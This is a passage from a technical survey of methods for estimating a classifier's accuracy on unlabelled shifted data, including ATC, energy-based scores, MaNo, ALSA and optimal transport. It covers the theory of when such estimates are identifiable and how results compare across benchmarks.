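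| Photographs of 200 bird species, corrupted | 3 | .796 | .761 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | .711 | .859 |
| ImageNet-3D, with fog, blur and flash that follow the depth of the scene | 5 | .690 | .985 |

Mean energy beat ATC in three of the sixteen combinations of network and test collection. The type of network seems to matter. The three networks in the ImageNet experiment by Peng and colleagues were all older convolutional networks. For one of these, DenseNet, Deng and colleagues also found that mean energy nearly matched ATC on ImageNet-C (0.976 against 0.977). On the same data, mean energy did much worse for two newer designs. It scored 0.670 for a vision transformer, where ATC scored 0.977, and 0.269 for ConvNeXt, where ATC was also low at 0.409.

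The vision transformer on ImageNet-3D is the extreme case, with an R² of 0.081 for mean energy and 0.991 for ATC. Average confidence had an R² of 0.983, so the network's probabilities followed its accuracy closely. An input's log-sum-exp is a function of its probabilities plus the common level of its logits. The likely cause of mean energy's low R² is therefore that level, which must have changed from one kind of corruption to another with little relation to accuracy. Softmax removes the level, so it did not affect ATC or average confidence.

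Ranking different models is harder, as expected from the argument about shift and scale. Tu and colleagues applied their ranking method, which measures how confident and how varied a model's predictions are, to logits instead of probabilities and saw "no obvious correlation" with accuracy. They give no figures, and their method is not a plain average, so this is only indirect evidence about the mean largest logit or mean energy.

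Deng and colleagues report an average Spearman's ρ with true accuracy of 0.416 for mean energy and 0.760 for ATC, though the averages they print for their three groups of datasets imply 0.377 for energy. On ImageNet-V2, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly (ρ = 0.994), while mean energy had a ρ of −0.230. On the other ImageNet variants, ρ was between 0.308 and 0.510 for mean energy and at least 0.828 for ATC.

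Mean energy beat ATC in two cases. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, mean energy scored 0.634 and ATC scored 0.220. On the hospital slides, the scores were 0.323 and 0.111, both poor. ATC did badly on both datasets, and someone with unlabelled images would not know to switch to energy.

The direction of these correlations is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues define energy with the minus sign and remark that high energy generally means low confidence, so accuracy should fall as energy rises. But they list energy as expected to rise with accuracy. They say they reversed the sign of two other scores to make the results comparable, and don't say whether they did so for energy. If they computed energy as defined, the 0.634 on noisy images means that models with smaller logits were more accurate, so ranking the models by large logits would have given nearly the reverse of the right order.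 Peng and colleagues also describe the relationship both ways in their text, although in their formula and their plot of foggy images, energy is lower when the model is right. R² is the same either way, so this uncertainty does not affect the accuracy-estimation results.

### Normalising energy over the dataset

Peng and colleagues proposed a modified score, meta-distribution energy (MDE). It applies softmax to the energies Eᵢ of all inputs i in a dataset, whereas a classifier applies it to the logits of one input.

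MDE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ exp(Eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Eₖ) ]

The MDE formula simplifies to the log-sum-exp of the energies minus their mean. Suppose three inputs have energies of −10, −8 and −6. The log-sum-exp is −5.86 and the mean is −8, so MDE is 2.14. If every energy falls by 10, MDE is still 2.14, because a shift that is the same for all inputs cancels out. If instead all three energies are −8, the mean is unchanged but MDE drops to 1.10. MDE therefore measures how widely the energies are spread, and is not a smoother version of their average.

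MDE also depends on the size of the dataset. Including every input twice raises it from 2.14 to 2.84, although the model's accuracy is the same, because the formula implicitly includes a ln n term. Corrupted copies of one test set all have the same size, so this doesn't affect comparisons between them. Comparing datasets of different sizes requires subtracting ln n or sampling the same number of inputs from each.

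MDE is not on the scale of accuracy, so Peng and colleagues convert it in four steps.

1. Make many corrupted copies of a labelled test set with software.
2. Measure the model's accuracy and its MDE on each copy.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from MDE.
4. Compute MDE on the unlabelled target data and read the accuracy off the line.

This takes more preparation than ATC, which needs only the unmodified labelled source data. It also relies on the corrupted copies resembling the shift in the target data, a limitation Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

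In the experiments, MDE did better than mean energy, though usually by a small margin. On corrupted ImageNet the R² rose from 0.953 to 0.960, and on MNLI from 0.595 to 0.680. The gains were larger on natural shifts, where the average error fell from 2.88 to 1.78 points for CIFAR-10 variants and from 7.52 to 5.48 points for ImageNet variants. ATC's errors on the same data were 8.15 and 11.51 points. On the hospital slides, the average error was 2.93 points for MDE, 3.21 for mean energy and 7.46 for ATC.

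Peng and colleagues also offer a theorem connecting MDE with the classifier's loss, but its proof does not support the method, so the case for MDE has to rest on the experiments. The proof treats one input at a time, and the MDE of a single input is always zero because a softmax over one number is 1. The theorem's difference between MDE and the loss is therefore just the negative of the loss. This shows that a classifier's loss is small when its prediction is right, which was already known, but does not show whether the spread of energies over a dataset follows accuracy.

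MDE did worse in other researchers' experiments. Xie and colleagues tested it on data where the shift is a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, MDE's average R² was 0.045, compared with 0.897 on corrupted ImageNet in the same study. Xie and colleagues do not explain the drop. The styles in PACS contain different numbers of images, so the ln n term could have contributed if they did not correct for it.

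### MaNo: a cautious softmax and a matrix norm

When the data shift, each logit contains some error, and the exponential in softmax magnifies it. An error of 3 in one logit multiplies that class's exponential by about 20. To limit this effect, Xie and colleagues proposed a score called MaNo, which replaces the exponential with the first three terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2, when the model seems unreliable on the target data.

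MaNo has three steps.

1. Measure how far the model's probabilities are, on average, from giving every class the same probability. If the result is above 5, use the ordinary exponential. If it is 5 or less, use 1 + z + z²/2 and subtract the smallest of the resulting values from all of them.
2. Divide the values for each input by their sum, so that they add up to one, as in softmax. Call the results qᵢⱼ.
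3. Raise every q to the fourth power, average over all inputs and classes, and take the fourth root.

MaNo = ( (1/nK) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ⁴ )^(1/4)

With the ordinary exponential, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a MaNo score of 0.51. With three classes, the lowest possible score is 0.33, when the classes are equally probable, and the highest is 0.76, when one class has all the probability. The fourth power gives large probabilities most of the weight. Xie and colleagues prove that the score always falls as the average uncertainty of the predictions, measured by a quantity related to entropy, rises. With the exponential, MaNo depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is closer to average confidence than to an average of logits.

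The other branch does depend on the raw logits, so the shift problem returns. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give q = (.73, .27, 0), while 12, 11 and 10 give (.68, .32, 0), although the softmax probabilities are identical. Strongly negative logits can also get large weights, because z² is large for them too. The logits 2, 1 and −5 give q = (.29, 0, .71), so the class with the lowest softmax probability gets most of the weight.

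The cut-off of 5 also needs care, because the quantity in step 1 has two versions. In the formula that Xie and colleagues print, it is always at least ln K, which exceeds 5 with more than 148 classes, so the rule as printed would always choose the exponential for ImageNet. Deng and colleagues describe the quantity as the divergence from equal probabilities, which is smaller by ln K and can be close to zero for any number of classes. An implementation has to use one version, and the two may lead to different branches for the same model.

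Xie and colleagues report that their rule picked the exponential for artificial corruptions and new subpopulations, and the cautious version for natural shifts. MaNo had its largest advantage on the natural shifts. The figures below are R², averaged over three networks.

| Test data | ATC | MDE | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | .486 | .045 | .891 |
| Office-Home: household and office objects in several styles | .480 | .339 | .854 |
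| DomainNet: a larger collection in several styles | .507 | .419 | .899 |
| RxRx1: microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches | .779 | .940 | .977 |

To test how much the choice of branch matters, they ran MaNo on ResNet18 with the ordinary softmax throughout. On PACS, R² fell from 0.827 to 0.541 without the cautious version. On Office-Home, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.926 and 0.929. Applying the same rule to average confidence helped slightly on Office-Home and hurt slightly on PACS, so it isn't a general fix for overconfidence.

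Deng and colleagues, who share an author with the MaNo paper, found a smaller advantage for MaNo. In accuracy estimation, its average R² was 0.882, well above mean energy's 0.795 but just short of ATC's 0.891. In ranking, its average ρ was 0.667, against 0.416 for mean energy, 0.656 for average softmax confidence and 0.760 for ATC. Normalising the logits closed most of the gap between mean energy and ATC, but the resulting score performed only about as well as average confidence.

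### ALSA: learning which logits to trust

ALSA, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates each prediction's chance of being right from the position of its logits. It learns the relationship from labelled source data, with the help of reference points called anchors. An anchor has a position a among the logits, a strength p, which is positive where predictions tend to be right and negative where they tend to be wrong, and a number v that sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The combined influence on an input with logits z is

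influence(z) = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−vⱼ² · dist(z, aⱼ)²)

and a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−influence)), turns it into a probability. Suppose a single anchor has p = 3 and v = 2. An input exactly at the anchor has an influence of 3 and an estimated 95% chance of being right. At a distance of 0.5 the influence is 1.10 and the chance is 75%.

1. Run the classifier on labelled validation data, and note for each input its logits and whether the prediction was right.
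2. Place anchors at randomly chosen validation inputs, and adjust their positions, strengths and fading rates until the estimated probabilities fit the right and wrong predictions.
3. Stop when the average estimated probability equals the true validation accuracy almost exactly.
4. Run the classifier on the target data and average the estimated probabilities.

For a target input far from every anchor, the influence is close to zero, and the sigmoid would give the prediction a 50% chance of being right. ALSA replaces this with 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing among K classes.

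Like ATC, ALSA matches the source accuracy by construction and assumes that what it learned on the source data still holds on the target data. ALSA can also treat the classes separately. In the bird example, one class needed a higher confidence than the other for its predictions to be reliable, which a single ATC threshold cannot represent.

However, ALSA does not keep all the information in the logits. It uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. Logits of (1, −1) and (5, −5) are at distance zero from each other, so ALSA gives both the same chance of being right, although their softmax confidences are .88 and .99995. Doubling all the logits likewise leaves every distance unchanged. ALSA thus discards the scale of the logits but keeps some information about their common level, while softmax keeps the scale and discards the common level.

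Liu and colleagues tested it on images, texts and a network of scientific papers that cite one another. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. The last row is also averaged over four kinds of network.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews from new reviewers | 3.70 | 5.90 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.27 | 13.63 | 3.09 |
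| Office objects photographed in other settings | 38.67 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.57 | 2.28 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100C | 9.46 | 3.85 | 6.56 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| Scientific papers from later years | 9.06 | 25.31 | 1.30 |

ATC was clearly better on the corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-V2, and ALSA on the rest. Several experiments favored ALSA, which handles uneven classes well, because Liu and colleagues had deliberately made the source data unbalanced. In the digit task, the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. Some averages are also unstable. ATC's error on the office objects averaged 41.55, with a standard deviation of 33 points over the three runs. Under the most severe corruptions, ALSA tended to overestimate accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relationship between logits and correct answers that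 the anchors had learned from source data.

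## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

ATC, DoC and ALSA all learn something from the source data and apply it to the target data. Garg and colleagues proved that this cannot work without an assumption about the target labels. Even if we know the source distribution, including its labels, and the target distribution of inputs exactly, we can work out the target accuracy of any classifier if and only if our assumptions leave a single possibility for how the target labels depend on the inputs.

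### Two targets with identical inputs

In this example, inputs are of two kinds, A and B, and belong to two classes, 0 and 1. In the source data the classes are equally common, 90% of the inputs in class 0 are A, and 30% of those in class 1 are A. The classifier predicts 0 for A and 1 for B, so it gets 80% of source inputs right.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Share the classifier gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
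| Input A | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Input B | 5 | 35 | 87.5% |

In the unlabelled target data, 90% of the inputs are A. The classifier's accuracy there depends on why A has become more common.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but an input of a given kind has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. The classifier is still right on 75% of the A inputs and 87.5% of the B inputs, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 76.25%.

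Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Input A makes up 90% of class 0 and 30% of class 1, so a target with 90% A must consist entirely of class 0. The classifier is then right on every A and wrong on every B, so its accuracy is 90%.

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which figure is correct. If the labels could depend on the inputs in any way, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. A larger target sample doesn't help, because it gives a more precise picture of the inputs but no information about how they got their labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for the related problem of listing the classes an input might belong to. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption,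 though. If 95% of the target inputs were A, label shift alone could not explain it, because no mix of the two classes produces more than 90%.

The estimators still give an answer. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the source data, with confidence .75 on A and .875 on B. AC and DoC both estimate the target accuracy at 76.25%, the covariate-shift answer. ATC needs a way to break ties, because with only two confidence values no threshold separates exactly 80 of the 100 source inputs. If it counts all the B inputs and a random two-thirds of the A inputs as correct, it matches the source accuracy but estimates the target accuracy at 70%, which is wrong under both assumptions. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class, as Li and colleagues propose, brings the estimate back to 76.25%. None of these methods gives 90%, the answer under the other assumption.

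### Why estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier

Suppose two different rules for the target labels are both compatible with everything known. The proof constructs a classifier whose accuracy differs between them. Wherever the rules disagree, it predicts a class that is more likely under the first rule than under the second. In the example, this classifier predicts 0 for every input, and its accuracy would be 68.75% under covariate shift and 100% under label shift. A method that gave the correct accuracy for every classifier could therefore be used to work out how the target labels depend on the inputs, which is enough to build the best possible classifier for the target.

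Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with a single measurement per input, whose values follow one bell curve for each class. They state that assuming covariate shift gives a different error rate from assuming label shift for every classifier, but they miss an exception because of a sign error in their derivation. If the source classes are balanced and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the two curves, both assumptions give the source error rate, whatever the mix of classes in the target. With any other cut-off, the two assumptions give different error rates, so their broader conclusion that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift still holds.

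### Estimating accuracy under a stated assumption

If we assume covariate shift or label shift, labelled source data are enough to estimate the target accuracy. We weight each source input by how much more common its kind is in the target than in the source.

- Under covariate shift, the weights depend on the input. A goes from 60% of the source to 90% of the target, so each A counts 1.5 times, and each B counts 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times. The 45 correct A inputs become 67.5 and the 35 correct B inputs become 8.75, which add up to 76.25.
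- Under label shift, the weights depend on the class. The share q of class 0 in the target has to satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.9, so q = 1. Each class 0 input counts twice and class 1 inputs count for nothing, so the 45 correct A inputs become 90.

Weighting source data by input works only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data, because a missing kind has no source inputs to weight.

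The hospital slides fit neither label shift nor covariate shift well. Half the patches were tumour at both the old hospitals and the new one, so label shift alone would have left accuracy at 93.2%, but it fell to 70.3%. Covariate shift may be closer, since a tumour patch is still tumour whatever its stain, but new stains can produce colours that no source image contains.

To get around this, Garg and colleagues suggest computing the weights from a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label, when such a summary exists. On the slides, this might be the shape and arrangement of the cells without their colour. The method should work only if the classifier also ignores everything outside the summary. If the classifier reacts to the colour of the stain, its accuracy could fall by twenty points while the cell shapes and arrangements stayed equally common in both sets of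 slides, which would make all the weights 1.

Other work makes different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to change together, and gives conditions under which the accuracy is still identifiable. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods still assume covariate shift. That paper tries to handle a changed population and faults in the data at the same time.

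### When average confidence equals accuracy

If a classifier is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence on that data equals its accuracy. The proof takes one line: E[c] = E[P(correct | c)] = P(correct), where c is the maximum confidence and E is the average over the target distribution.

accuracy = E[ P(correct | c) ] = E[ c ]

Accuracy is the average of P(correct | c) over all predictions, where c is a prediction's confidence. If the classifier is calibrated on this data, P(correct | c) equals c, so its accuracy equals its average confidence.

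Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, for a calibrated classifier, the average confidence of a sample is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy and approaches the true value as the sample grows. The estimate's variance is at most 1/(4n) for n inputs, so its standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points with 100 inputs and half a point with 10,000.

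Treating each prediction as a coin toss with its own chance of being correct gives a range for the accuracy of a particular batch. For 200 predictions, half at confidence 0.8 and half at 0.6, the number correct has a standard deviation of 6.3 around the expected 140. The accuracy would usually lie between about 64% and 76%, even with perfect calibration.

The same identity holds within each predicted class. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, uses it to estimate how often each kind of verdict is right. The paper also notes that a calibration fitted on one period's labelled data is not guaranteed to hold after the traffic changes.

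ATC can be wrong even when the classifier is calibrated on the target data. In the A and B example, the classifier remains perfectly calibrated under covariate shift, and AC correctly estimates its accuracy as 76.25%, but ATC estimates 70%. In general, ATC is correct for a calibrated classifier only if the share of inputs above the threshold happens to equal the average confidence.

### Why calibration on source data does not carry over

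Calibration fails most obviously when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Under label shift in the example, the classifier has a confidence of .75 on A, where it is always right, and .875 on B, where it is always wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a classifier's probabilities are biased towards the mix of classes it was trained on when that mix changes. Kalita and Singh studied retinal scan classifiers and found many wrong predictions that stayed the same when the image was slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. Correcting for the difference in class mix between the training and test sets closed about 40% of the gap between the models' accuracy and the stability of their predictions.

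A rule may also change outright, as when fraudsters adopt a method that used to be typical of honest customers. A model can then be as confident as before in predictions that are now wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring systems whose labels arrive late, concludes that confidence-based estimators fail here. It cites work in which estimates remain reliable under gradual, smooth changes in the data but not under abrupt ones.

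Covariate shift can also break calibration, even though the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.8 on both sharp and blurred photographs, and is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. If half the source photographs are sharp, it is right on 80% of the source photographs overall, so it is calibrated on the source. If only a fifth of the target photographs are sharp, it is right on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71% of the target photographs, but its confidence is still 0.8. The classifier stayed calibrated in the A and B example because each confidence value belonged to only one kind of input.

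*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) turned this into an exact condition. Under covariate shift, the classifier is as well calibrated on the target as on the source if and only if, at every level of confidence, the inputs that receive that confidence have the same average true chance of belonging to the class in question in both datasets. The inputs may still be very different. In the paper's example, the source inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 and the target inputs are centred on 0.5, but the confidence and the true chance depend only on the distance from zero. The inputs −1 and 1 both have a confidence of .75 and a true chance of .5, so the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets.

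Nobody can check the condition directly, because it involves the true chances on the target. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra output layer trained on source labels, then train the network to satisfy the condition on unlabelled target inputs. One test used two collections of handwritten digits as source data and photographs of house numbers as target data. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

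| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on source data | Training by Dong and colleagues | Calibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling on source data barely helped. A method that weights the source inputs to resemble the target did little better, with errors of 63.7, 59.4 and 72.9 points. The new training procedure cut the error by roughly half or more, but it changes the network, so it cannot be used to evaluate a finished one. AC's error never exceeds the calibration error, and the two are equal if a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level. For LeNet-5 after temperature scaling, AC could therefore overestimate accuracy by as much as 61 points.

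Handwriting and house numbers differ greatly, and smaller shifts do less damage. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, each dataset distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for mild distortions, but the error grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better for strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

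Kivimäki and colleagues object that researchers have shown this decline only for softmax classifiers calibrated by temperature scaling, and that other calibration methods might hold up better. Ovadia and colleagues tested several alternatives, and calibration worsened for those too, though less for some. The objection still matters when comparing estimators, because AC may look worse than it needs to with temperature scaling alone. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025), by some of the same researchers, also starts from calibrated confidence scores.

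### A model in which ATC is provably right

ATC does not require calibration. Garg and colleagues proved that it estimates accuracy correctly in a simple setting where the classifier's confidence can be badly wrong. Each input has two features. The reliable feature, x₁, is positive for class 1 and negative for class −1, so it determines the label. The spurious feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and usually matches the label in the source data, but has no real connection to it. The marks that let the pneumonia network identify a hospital played a similar role.

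A classifier that used only x₁ would never be wrong. But earlier work showed that training on a limited sample usually gives the spurious feature some weight as well. Let the classifier compute

m = x₁ + 0.6 x₂

and predict class 1 if m is positive and class −1 otherwise. Its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|m|)), so the confidence depends only on the size of m, here called the margin.

Let x₁ be uniform between 0.2 and 1.4 for class 1, with class −1 as the mirror image. In the majority group, where x₂ matches the label, m lies between 0.8 and 2.0, so every prediction is right. In the minority group, where x₂ has the wrong sign, m lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The classifier is wrong whenever x₁ is below 0.6, which happens for a third of the group (0.4/1.2).

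On the source data, ATC sets its threshold at a margin of 0.2, or a confidence of .55.

| x₁ in the minority group | Share of the group | Prediction | Margin | ATC counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1/6 | wrong | 0.2 to 0.4 | right |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/6 | wrong | 0 to 0.2 | wrong |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1/6 | right | 0 to 0.2 | wrong |
| 0.8 to 1.4 | 1/2 | right | 0.2 to 0.8 | right |

ATC misjudges a third of the predictions on the minority group, but its two kinds of mistake cancel, so it correctly estimates that a third of those predictions are wrong. It also correctly counts none of the predictions on the majority group as wrong, because their margins are all at least 0.8. Its estimate therefore stays right for any mix of the two groups. The table compares ATC with AC and DoC when a tenth of the source inputs are in the minority group.

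| Minority share | True accuracy | ATC | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (source) | 96.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 68.9% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 60.3% | 79.5% |

AC underestimates accuracy throughout because this classifier is underconfident. DoC corrects for the underconfidence on the source data, but average confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as the minority share grows, so DoC overestimates accuracy by nearly ten points when the share reaches 90%.

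The labels depend on the inputs in the same way in the source and target data, so this is a covariate shift, and weighting the source data should work too. Garg and colleagues tried this by sorting inputs into bins by confidence. They got the right answer with more than five bins of equal width, but not with 100 bins holding equal numbers of inputs.

With a finite sample, the accuracy of ATC depends on the number of minority inputs in the source data, because all the errors occur on those inputs. For 10,000 validation inputs with a minority share of 10%, Garg and colleagues' bound is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their proof appears to include only one of two sampling errors, and including both would double the bound. Both this bound and their bound of about 3 points for data without a shift are worst cases.

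### When errors and low confidence stop moving together

The theorem allows the mix of groups to change, but not the distribution of inputs within a group. Suppose the range of x₁ in the target shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.7. The classifier is still wrong when x₁ is below 0.6, which now covers 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the minority group. ATC counts inputs with a margin under 0.2 as errors. These are the inputs with x₁ above 0.4, which make up 60% of the group. If half the target inputs are in the minority group, the true accuracy is 60%, but the ATC estimate is 70%.

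The shrinkage removed mostly inputs that the classifier got right. Confident mistakes, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4, grew from a sixth of the minority group to 40%, while correct predictions below the threshold grew only to 20%. The two therefore no longer cancel in the accuracy estimate.

Garg and colleagues present shrinking the range as a cause of overestimation, but in this example the estimate stays exact until the upper end drops below 0.8. Until then, the inputs that disappear are all ones that the classifier gets right and ATC counts as correct. Changing the lower end makes the estimate too low instead. If x₁ runs from 0.4 to 1.4, the classifier gets 20% of the minority group wrong, but ATC counts 40% as wrong.

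None of these changes alters how labels depend on inputs, and every kind of target input also appears in the source data. The target accuracy is therefore identifiable, and a method that weighted the source inputs correctly would find it. ATC fails because it relies on a different assumption, that the share of inputs below the threshold and the share of errors change by the same amount from source to target.

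P_target(score < t) − P_source(score < t) = P_target(wrong) − P_source(wrong)

This is equivalent to ATC's two kinds of mistake cancelling on the target, the general condition under which Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work. It is exact, but checking it requires target labels because the right-hand side contains the unknown accuracy.

ATC stays right however the mix of groups changes if, within every group, the share of inputs below the threshold equals the share of errors. This is why it works in the toy model, where both shares are zero in the majority group and a third in the minority group. In the A and B example, ATC counts a third of the A inputs as wrong when a quarter are, and none of the B inputs as wrong when an eighth are. The overcount and undercount cancel only at the source's mix of 60% A and 40% B.

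Anyone with labelled source data can make this comparison for groups they can identify. The tumour classifier's training slides came from three hospitals, so one could compare the two shares on held-out patches from each. If they differed widely between hospitals, ATC would be unreliable even for a new mix of patients from those three. If they agreed, that would be encouraging, but ATC could still be unreliable at a fourth hospital, whose stains might change the inputs within every group.

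## Experiments that follow one model across many datasets

Theory gives the condition under which ATC estimates accuracy correctly, but not how often real shifts meet it. To find out, researchers compare one trained classifier's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy on many target datasets. Each dataset gives one pair of numbers, so 95 corrupted copies of a test set give 95 pairs.

The pairs show how far the estimates miss on average, whether they miss in one direction, and whether they rise and fall with the accuracy. They don't show which of two classifiers is better. Suppose the estimates are always 4 points too high for classifier X and 4 points too low for classifier Y. For each classifier, the estimates have an MAE of 4 points and an R² of 1. But if the true accuracies at a new hospital are 70% for X and 76% for Y, the estimates are 74% and 72%, so the worse classifier has the higher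 estimate.

Many experiments average over several networks to check that a result doesn't depend on one design. They still compare each estimate with the accuracy of the network it came from, so averaging doesn't remove this limitation.

### The 2022 comparison

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with AC, DoC and two other methods, importance re-weighting (IM) and generalised disagreement equality (GDE). IM weights the source data by confidence bin, as in their test on the two-feature model, and here it uses ten bins. GDE needs a second classifier, trained with the same recipe but different randomness, and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which the two classifiers disagree.

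For most image tasks, they trained two kinds of convolutional network, DenseNet121 and a ResNet with 18 or 50 layers. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, and for handwritten digits, they used a small fully connected network. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each had 95 corrupted target datasets and a few natural ones, satellite photographs had 12, sorted by year and continent, and Amazon reviews had two. They trained every network four times and averaged the errors.

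The table gives the MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling, with DenseNet121 for the photographs and cell images.

| Target data | AC | DoC | GDE | ATC-MC | ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
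| Satellite photographs | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.84 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Toxic comments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Handwritten digits | 14.81 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 2.40 | 3.50 |

One version of ATC or the other had the lowest error in every row, even compared with IM, which the table leaves out. The advantage varied more than the two to four times that Garg and colleagues give in their summary. ATC-NE's error was about a seventh of its best rival's on the natural ImageNet shifts, but on the cell images it beat AC by only 0.37 points. AC's error of 12.84 on satellite photographs is unreliable, because its standard deviation over the four training runs was 12.06. With ResNet50 on the same data, AC's error was 5.03.

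Temperature scaling reduced AC's error on the natural ImageNet shifts from 18.13 points to close to DoC's, which fell from 8.13 to 5.76. The two are close after scaling because DoC only corrects AC for miscalibration on the source data, and temperature scaling removes most of that miscalibration.

### Where temperature scaling hurt

On corrupted ImageNet, temperature scaling nearly doubled the error of ATC-NE, from 2.61 to 4.89 points. The error also rose with a second network, ResNet50, from 2.12 to 5.06 points. Garg and colleagues write that scaling substantially improved all methods, which fits most of their results but not these.

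Scaling also helped the same DenseNet121 in some cases. It cut ATC-NE's error on the natural shifts from 2.06 to 0.80, and ATC-MC's error on the corrupted images from 3.34 to 2.53. But a temperature fitted on source data can change the order of the inputs, and the new order may not suit a particular shift. Entropy depends on all 1,000 class probabilities, which might make it more sensitive to the temperature than the maximum confidence is.

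A user without target labels can't tell which case applies, but computing both scores gives a partial warning. If the ATC-MC and ATC-NE estimates differ by 6 points on the same data, at least one must be wrong by 3 points or more.

### New subpopulations

All the methods did much worse on BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. Living-17, for example, has 17 classes of living things, and Nonliving-26 has 26 classes of objects. A "novel" target set contains subclasses that the source data lack. Garg and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, because pretraining on ImageNet would have exposed them to those subclasses.

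| Task | Subpopulations in the target | AC | ATC-MC | ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | same | 10.88 | 3.88 | 4.19 |
| Entity-13 | novel | 21.64 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| Living-17 | same | 10.46 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17 | novel | 26.11 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 | same | 16.14 | 10.24 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26 | novel | 29.87 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

Both the "same" and "novel" target sets include corrupted and re-collected images, so the difference between them comes from the new subclasses. On Nonliving-26, the new subclasses raised ATC's error from about 10 points to between 18 and 20, and AC's from 16 to 30. An estimate that is off by 18 points is not useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, even if it is more accurate than every alternative.

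MAE doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, which matters here. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, repeated much of the comparison and plotted the estimates for individual target sets. AC and ATC often underestimated the error rate. On some Nonliving-26 sets, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% when the network got almost everything wrong. The theory predicts this failure when confident mistakes become more common without a similar increase in hesitant correct predictions.

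Lu and colleagues trace the optimism to what they call pseudo-label shift, a gap between the mix of classes a network predicts and the true mix. If half the patches at a new hospital contain tumour but the classifier predicts tumour for 80% of them, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong. If its confidence is 0.9 on every patch, AC still estimates its accuracy at 90%.

The proposed remedy, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assumes that the target has the same class mix as the source. It assigns a class to every target input so that the classes appear in the source proportions and the average probability that the classifier gave to the assigned classes is as high as possible. The estimated error rate is one minus that average. If the source has equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, and the classifier predicts tumour for eight of ten patches from the new hospital, COT has to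 reassign three of those eight to the healthy class.

estimated error = (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 34%

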